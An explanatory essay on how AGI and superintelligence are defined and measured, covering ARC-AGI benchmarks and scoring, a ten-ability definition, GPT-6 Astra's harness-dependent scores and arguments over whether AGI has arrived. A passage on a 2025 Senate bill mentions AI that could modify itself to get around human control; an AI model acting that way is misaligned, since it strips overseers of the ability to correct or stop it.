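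Chollet acknowledged the test's weaknesses. He had no measure of how difficult each puzzle was to generalise to, and no evidence that a good score predicted success at anything else. The marking was also strictly right or wrong, so a system gets the same mark however efficiently it solves a puzzle, even though the test is based on a definition of intelligence as efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

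ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but needed more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original. By then, developers could train models to do better even on puzzles the developers had never seen. As ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the solutions. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something the model has practised on.

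The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this has happened with both tests, intentionally or not. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, which is unsurprising, since Chollet put most of the original puzzles online in 2019. It is unclear how much seeing this data helped the model with the private puzzles.

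ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few possible actions and gets no instructions. She has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win, over a series of increasingly hard levels. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the older puzzles as a test of whether a system can apply an abstract idea to varied tasks, and the games as a test of whether it revises its ideas as new evidence comes in. Chollet had already suggested something similar in 2019, when he proposed letting test-takers ask for more examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed.

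The new scoring system measures efficiency. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score is (h ÷ a)², up to a cap slightly above the human standard. If the human takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, an AI that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent.

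ARC-AGI-3 scores only actions in the game, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without losing marks. The score therefore measures how efficiently a system uses experience, but does not measure how much computing it needs. The scoring formula also leaves out prior knowledge, which the Foundation tries to control for by keeping most of the games private and making them quite different from the public ones.

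In its own trials, researchers wrote supporting software, known as a harness, after studying three of the public games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of one game with one such harness and 0 percent without it. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. Much of the high score came from the researchers' understanding of games they had seen, so at launch the Foundation excluded such software from its official ranking. Leading models at the time scored below 1 percent, though later ones have done far better.

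The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person might fail many of the games.

The Foundation defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Success at ARC-AGI-3 would be some evidence of this, but "any skill" covers far more than grid games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The games are more varied than the original grids, which helps, but they don't show whether a system could learn to calm an angry customer or run a school.

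### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the opposite approach from Chollet by testing a wide range of abilities, including many that depend on education. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. A system must match what such a person can commonly do, but it doesn't have to equal the combined knowledge of every expert, as it would to count as high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey. Physical skills don't count, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

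Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many tests to large numbers of people and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember stories well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten, each worth up to 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

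They then tested GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Both are now old models.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding a rule, making a plan | 0 | 7 |
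| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning something and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
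| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A language model gains a large stock of knowledge in training, but the model itself keeps nothing from its conversations, although the company may save notes for it to read next time.

A system can have a gap like this and still get a high total score. With full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage, it would score 90 percent and seem close to AGI, even though its colleagues would have to explain the job to it again every morning. It could not get to know a client or learn from last month's mistakes.

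*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes using geometric means instead, which multiply the scores and take a root, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. Within general knowledge, for example, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, while the paper's geometric mean is 6.3.

A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. Getting 6.3 requires replacing the zero with about 0.0001 on a scale of 100. If the replacement is 1, GPT-4 gets about 40 for general knowledge. For GPT-5's full profile, replacing the zero in memory storage with 1 gives about 39, replacing it with 0.0001 gives about 15, and leaving it at 0 gives 0. The ordinary average understates the importance of a missing ability, but the geometric mean depends heavily on a replacement value that nobody can measure. Publishing the whole profile, as Hendrycks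 and colleagues did, is safer.

The equal weights are also open to question. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to give priority to breadth, but they make speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer accurately, as important as reasoning. GPT-5 would score 44 percent if memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63 percent if memory storage didn't count at all. As long as every ability counts, the weights don't affect when a system reaches 100 percent, because it needs full marks in all of them. They matter to people who use the yearly rise in the total to estimate when a system will get there.

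Requiring full marks in every ability may be too strict. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but few people would say she lacked general intelligence.

Some researchers have deeper doubts about giving human tests to machines. Discussing an earlier proposal of this kind in 2007, Legg and Hutter pointed out that human tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written to answer test questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine built that way could get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else. Chollet thought that psychologists' lists of abilities could inspire AI tests but were too closely modelled on people to serve as a strict template. He would also have left out reading and writing, since people acquire them through experience and a system that learns efficiently should be able to do the same.

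The statistics behind the theory are also about people. When a person repeats a long string of digits backwards, a psychologist can infer something about her other abilities, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A computer can reverse a million digits, but this reveals almost nothing about whether it can plan a holiday. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, but they would need similar statistics on many AI systems to show that their ten categories suit machines as well.

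They reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list of abilities has to start with them. They also test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a way to find out what a system can't do, but a less convincing guarantee that a system scoring 100 percent could do everything an educated adult can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, for instance, that neither this definition nor Chollet's specifies whether doing well at tasks set by somebody else is enough.

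### A machine that has not been to school

A hypothetical machine starts with only about as much core knowledge as a small child, but it learns any new game, skill or subject with as little practice as a bright adult would need.

By Chollet's measure, it is at least as intelligent as a person, because it gains a great deal of skill from very little knowledge and experience. It would probably also do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, since it would quickly learn to earn rewards in most simple environments.

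On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the machine would score zero for general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and retrieving what it has learned, because it hasn't learned anything. If it scored 8 points for reasoning, 6 each for working memory and memory storage, 4 each for vision and speed, and 2 for hearing, its total would be 30 percent, slightly above GPT-4 and far below GPT-5. If its education took five years, a forecaster using Chollet's definition would date AGI to the day its makers switched it on, and one using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would date AGI five years later.

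## Whether today's systems count as AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said soon afterwards that AGI had arrived. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented Brockman's remark alongside the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

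Stronger models have come out since the original GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported mid-November scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 57 for the original Astra. The original Astra is still the most useful to study, because ARC Prize tested it in two ways and published both results in detail.

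### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, when ARC Prize used its Standard harness. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Before each move, the model may produce a long stretch of reasoning about how the game works. With the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over to the next move. This is roughly like a human player forgetting everything between moves except what she wrote on a card. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's own software preserves the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

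The scores at different reasoning settings suggest that forgetting caused most of the gap. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on this setting, but with the Provider Adapter it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with reasoning set to "none".

OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the test software for Sol's low scores. ARC Prize replied that it needed to use the same setup for every company's models to compare them fairly. When Astra came out, many news stories compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next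 Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done so too, and gave 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent as the proper comparison.

The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what OpenAI has built, because most definitions of AGI apply to a whole system, including its memory software. This software also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1 percent on a single game. ARC Prize is stricter and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

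Astra also learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, on 96 percent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but it still wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said that evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

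People are still much cheaper than AI at these games. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,400 attempts. The difference in cost doesn't affect whether a system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but it would matter for the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence, which has to be cheaper than human workers.

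ARC Prize's *Results* lists nearly perfect scores for newer models, with GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, so these figures don't show that any model has solved the games under the Standard conditions.

### Long assignments and research

Jobs involve longer and messier tasks than games. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the model's successor scored 5.2 points higher on a measure that gives partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, with each task taking roughly 40 minutes.

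OpenAI also reported how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra performed on a test of financial and data analysis. The model had to find answers in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. It answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

The 62.5 percent result could mean that every question is equally hard and the model gets each one right about 91 percent of the time, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. An assignment that needs twenty such answers would then be free of errors only about 15 percent of the time. The result could also mean that the model always succeeds on 62.5 percent of the questions and always fails on the rest. An employer could then give the hard questions to a person, whereas random mistakes would force somebody to check everything. Human analysts make mistakes too, so judging the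 model fairly would require their results on the same questions.

Some users have had trouble with long tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra stops to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found the model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. These complaints don't show how often the problems occur, but a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't rule them out.

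AI's best results in mathematics are now far beyond what almost anyone could do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent checks with good results, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

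In November's results, human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret what the machines produced, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The systems' need for this help counts against calling them "highly autonomous", which OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI, but it is weak evidence about whether they are intelligent.

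People can also easily credit one system with the achievements of several. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the solution, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Verdicts under each definition

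| Definition | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work | Good but uneven scores on samples of office work; people still direct major research | Disputed |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Strong results in many fields | Probably met, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
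| Greenblatt's standard | The best professionals' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | Exceptional mathematics; frequent failures on long assignments | Not shown |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 percent of the time in a Turing test | Open; the SAT condition may exclude current models |
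| Metaculus, first general AI system | Harder tests, including assembly of a model Ferrari | Strong coding and academic results, which don't cover the assembly task | Not shown |
| Universal intelligence | No threshold | Nobody can compute the score | No verdict possible |
| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Human efficiency on grid games | Not shown |
| Ten abilities of an educated adult | Full marks in all ten | GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with zero for storing memories | GPT-5 failed; open for newer models |
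| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Machines still can't do many physical jobs | Not met |

The Charter's definition is the hardest to apply. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional work, which leaves open whether the model meets the Charter's economic standard. OpenAI did test GPT-6.2 Astra on an internal successor to GDPval, where it scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't show how the model compares with people, which is the comparison the Charter's definition requires.

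High-level machine intelligence is much easier to judge because it requires machines to be able to do every task, so a single task they can't do rules it out.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made an early version of this case in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many faults. They argued that the important change was the move from systems built for one task to systems that could attempt almost any task described in words, and that later improvements were a matter of degree.

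Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, gave a fuller argument in *Nature* in 2026. As Johnson sets it out in an article for the university, it goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence means doing well, and not just superficially, in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike brain or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these.
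3. We should judge machines by the same sort of evidence that we use for people, starting with conversation and moving up to expert work.
4. Language models hold conversations well enough to pass for people, win gold medals at academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Chen and his colleagues answer several common objections to calling language models intelligent. They argue that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories. Nor does lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was not in doubt. They answer the objection that the models lack autonomy by treating autonomy as separate from intelligence.

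The third premise is the weakest, because skill at one mental task predicts skill at others less reliably in language models than in people. A model can solve olympiad problems and then get stuck in a loop halfway through a spreadsheet, so a medal is weaker evidence of general ability in a model. Chen and his colleagues could fairly reply that models now do well in so many areas that this unevenness matters less than it used to, but most of those areas have questions with clear answers.

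### The case against

The AI researcher Yann LeCun bases his case on learning and the physical world. When Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, known as level 5 self-driving. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he contrasted this with the roughly 20 hours most 17-year-olds take to learn to drive, and added that robots can't match what an 8-year-old does without training.

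LeCun was arguing about superintelligence, but his examples also count against AGI if AGI has to include physical skills, which *Levels of AGI* and the test based on ten abilities both leave out. His point about learning speed is harder to dismiss by choosing a definition, because Chollet and ARC Prize define intelligence as efficient learning. Still, the 20 hours come after 17 years of watching traffic, judging distances and moving about. Astra's efficiency on unfamiliar games is also evidence that software can learn some new things as quickly as people do.

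Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has a different objection. His response to Huang referred to ten very different tasks that he had proposed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. On this approach, anyone who claims that AGI exists should first agree to a list of tasks and then show that a system can do them. This avoids choosing the test after seeing the results, though another critic could always ask for different tasks.

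Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, apparently doesn't think it has arrived either. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent after November's scientific results.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Asking what evidence would change each side's mind can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about definitions. If a robot learned to drive in 20 hours, LeCun would lose one of his best examples, but Chen and his colleagues would have no reason to change their view, because they don't think AGI needs to drive. That disagreement is about the definition of AGI, as are the questions of whether AGI must equal one educated person or the best expert in every field, and whether it must work alone or cheaply.

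Suppose a careful trial gave language models a thousand ordinary office tasks unlike those in any benchmark. If the models failed half of them, the result would count against the argument of Chen and his colleagues, who treat success on known tests as evidence of general competence. If the models did as well as experienced staff, Marcus would have less to object to. So the two sides also disagree about facts, especially how far test results carry over to other work, how often models fail on long tasks and how much help they need, and these questions are the more useful ones to investigate.

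A small poll suggests that researchers can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they are given the same definition. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. AGI already existed according to 22.3 percent of respondents (23 people), while 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 52.4 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* attributes the split partly to disagreement over the definition. That may be right, since "a wide range" is vague, but because everyone was given the same definition, some of the disagreement is probably about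 what the systems can do.

The poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the true share who think AGI exists could be from about 15 to 31 percent. About 44 percent of them came from Europe and only 21 percent from North America, where many of the leading laboratories are. They also answered before GPT-6.2 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out.

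### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers think it isn't worth arguing about whether today's systems count as AGI. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term gives a false impression of agreement and hides choices about what AI should be for. They would prefer that researchers state specific goals, such as a system that detects a particular disease. This would make progress easier to judge, but it leaves no term for the wide range of abilities that distinguishes a language-model agent from a chess engine.

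Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument the same year in *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. By "milestone" they mean a point at which something important changes, and they don't think any level of ability will suddenly transform the economy, because companies take years to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. Businesses and governments would therefore learn very little about what to do next from an announcement that AGI has arrived. The argument is convincing for most of the economy, but less so if AI can speed up AI research, because a laboratory can use a new model in its own research almost at once.

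The practical reply to both proposals is that people already use the term in contracts, laws and forecasts. Vague definitions of AGI complicate regulation, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by PYMNTS. One solution is to use dates instead, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they stopped tying their revenue-sharing payments to AGI. Forecasters can't do this because the date is what they are trying to predict, but they can specify the achievement they mean, as Metaculus and the 2023 survey did.

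## What artificial superintelligence means

Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but the term's meaning is about as unsettled as AGI's. Under most definitions, a superintelligence does better than people across a wide range of intellectual work. The definitions differ on which people it has to beat, how much of the work it has to cover and how large its lead has to be.

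### Definitions since 1965

Good required his "ultraintelligent machine" to far surpass every person in all intellectual activities. Taken literally, "all" would exclude a machine that designed superb computers but wrote bad poetry. Good recognized that the computers of his own day had uneven abilities. In a passage that organism.earth reprints, he wrote that they were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative.

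Bostrom's 1998 definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", allows exceptions in a few fields. It also doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) mentioned a human brain with extra circuitry as one possibility, so a superintelligence need not be artificial. But it does have to be an intellect. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are worse than a single brain in many fields; nobody can have a live conversation with the scientific community, for example.

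In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Performance is easier to observe than smartness, but "humans" is vaguer than "the best human brains". Bostrom gave the chess program Deep Fritz as an example of what the definition excludes. A chess engine that beats every person is superhuman at chess, but it isn't superintelligent because it can do nothing else. Adding superhuman programs for Go and protein folding would still leave most domains uncovered, such as advising a company on a merger.

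In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues call the top level artificial superintelligence. A system reaches this level by outperforming every human at most cognitive tasks, even if only by a small margin. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. The ban would cover AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "significantly" restores the requirement that superintelligence exceed human ability by a clear margin.

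A much lower standard appears in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, artificial superintelligence has three characteristics, or somebody could easily modify it to have them:

- it can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives;
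- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
- it can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The U.S. Senate bill's definition of superintelligence can cover a system that only matches people, which many researchers would call AGI. The definition also includes autonomy and a danger of losing control, which neither Good nor Bostrom included in their definitions. The difference could have large consequences, because the bill would have the Department of Energy develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. The bill had not become law by February 2026.

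### The White House and "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced ("frontier") models to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) summarises it, but neither mentions a definition of "super intelligence".

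An executive order that Trump signed the same day defines the term differently from researchers. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes a program that recommends films. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, called the change misleading, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

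The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That put the deadline in late November, but the order doesn't say whether the draft will be public, and only Congress can change the statute. The label may also spread to businesses. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) quotes Trump saying the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make it mandatory, though a binding rule would probably require a long procedure and might be challenged on free-speech grounds. Counting mentions of superintelligence in official documents after September 2026 will therefore show almost nothing about what machines can do.

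| Definition | Compared with | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far ahead |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly ahead |
| Levels of AGI, top level | Every human | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly ahead |
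| Senate bill, 2025 | Humans in general | Most domains or tasks | None; a match is enough |
| Executive order, 2026 | Nobody | Anything the law already calls AI | None |

### The best person, all of humanity, and a wide margin

People often merge three standards when they say a machine is smarter than humans. They may mean it is better than the best individual in every field, better than all of humanity working together, or better by a wide margin. The margin is separate from the other two standards because a machine could be slightly or far better than either an individual or a group.

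A machine could be far better than any individual human at a task and still achieve less than humans do together. Suppose the best mathematician alive solves 10 open problems a year, and all mathematicians together solve 5,000. A machine that solves 11 is better than the best individual, and one that solves 100 is better by a wide margin, but 100 is only 2 percent of the profession's output. To outdo the profession, a machine would have to solve more than 5,000. Even then, a simple count might mislead, because some achievements are beyond any individual. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, for example, and no single engineer could have designed everything that went to the Moon.

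Good, and Bostrom in his 1998 definition, compare the machine with individual humans and require it to surpass them by a wide margin. In the Statement on Superintelligence, "all humans" could mean each human or all of them together, though most readers probably take it to mean each. None of the definitions in the table clearly requires a machine to outdo humanity as a whole.

This matters for predictions about what a superintelligence could do. A single system slightly better than the best person at everything would have little chance of outthinking eight billion people, but its owner could copy it. With enough computers to run 1,000 copies of the machine that solves 11 problems a year, and enough problems that the copies can tackle separately, the owner would get 11,000 solutions a year, more than twice the profession's output. The practical gap between the two standards therefore depends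 partly on how many copies the available computers can run.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. Pablo explains in *Speed superintelligence* that one of these, a speed superintelligence, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

A human-level mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours. If a human colleague took a minute to answer its question, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, such a mind might partly avoid the problem of a slow outside world by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

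Whether this mind is superintelligent depends on whose mind was copied and what it is doing. A fast copy of an ordinary adult could learn most professions in a few days, if it could get teaching materials quickly enough, and would produce a great deal of competent work. But more time doesn't always lead to better ideas. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. The fast ordinary adult would probably fail Bostrom's 1998 standard in fields where the best people have ideas that others never reach. A fast copy of someone among the best in many fields would have a much stronger claim to being superintelligent.

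A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. It does best at work that divides into parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom earlier excluded companies from superintelligence. Existing companies still don't qualify, because they fall far short of this standard, but under this definition a sufficiently improved organisation could.

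If a laboratory ran a hundred thousand coordinated copies of an expert biochemist around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 420,000 people with 40-hour weeks. That is more people than specialize in almost any branch of biochemistry, but fewer than the world's several million researchers. The copies could check a hundred thousand candidate drugs at once. Their numbers would help much less with a proof in which every step depended on the one before, and in a live conversation they might be no better than one biochemist.

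Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 doctors are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if they are copies of one doctor and all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. To count as a collective superintelligence, the hundred thousand biochemists would have to retrain for different fields and learn to catch each other's errors.

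A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. The usual comparison is with animals. A dog can't understand what a mortgage is, and there may be concepts that are equally far beyond people.

The distinction between speed and quality superintelligence is useful in practice, though blurry in theory. One objection to it is that people can already solve any problem that a computer can, because a person with enough paper could carry out every step of any program. A quality superintelligence would then be just a very fast one. But a person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of work by a machine performing 10^15 steps per second. She also wouldn't need to understand what the steps were for, just as a clerk can copy a letter in a language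 he can't read.

If a mind used a concept no human can form, people could still test its results by checking whether its predictions about new materials came true, or by having a computer verify its proofs line by line. But a single such concept would not make the mind superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5* describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, which doesn't by itself imply being better at the tasks people can do. A mind that understood turbulence in a way nobody else could, but gave terrible legal advice, would meet Bostrom's general definition only if it also excelled in nearly every other field.

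### Objections to the concept

The definitions of superintelligence don't require all minds to be ranked on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. For example, a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but this doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people overall. Kelly is right that most minds can't be ranked on a single scale, but a mind that is better than another on every dimension is better overall, however the dimensions are weighted. A mind that is better on nine dimensions and worse on the tenth is harder to rank, and words like "practically" and "virtually" in the definitions leave open how many exceptions a superintelligence may have.

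Some tasks also have a ceiling. Any careful adult can force at least a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far exceed people at it. No machine could meet Good's standard of "all intellectual activities" if that includes games like this, which is a good reason to prefer Bostrom's "domains of interest".

More important limits come from the world itself. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, since a thousand is about ten doublings. Forecasting 90 days further ahead would need measurements about 35 trillion times as accurate, which greater intelligence alone can't provide.

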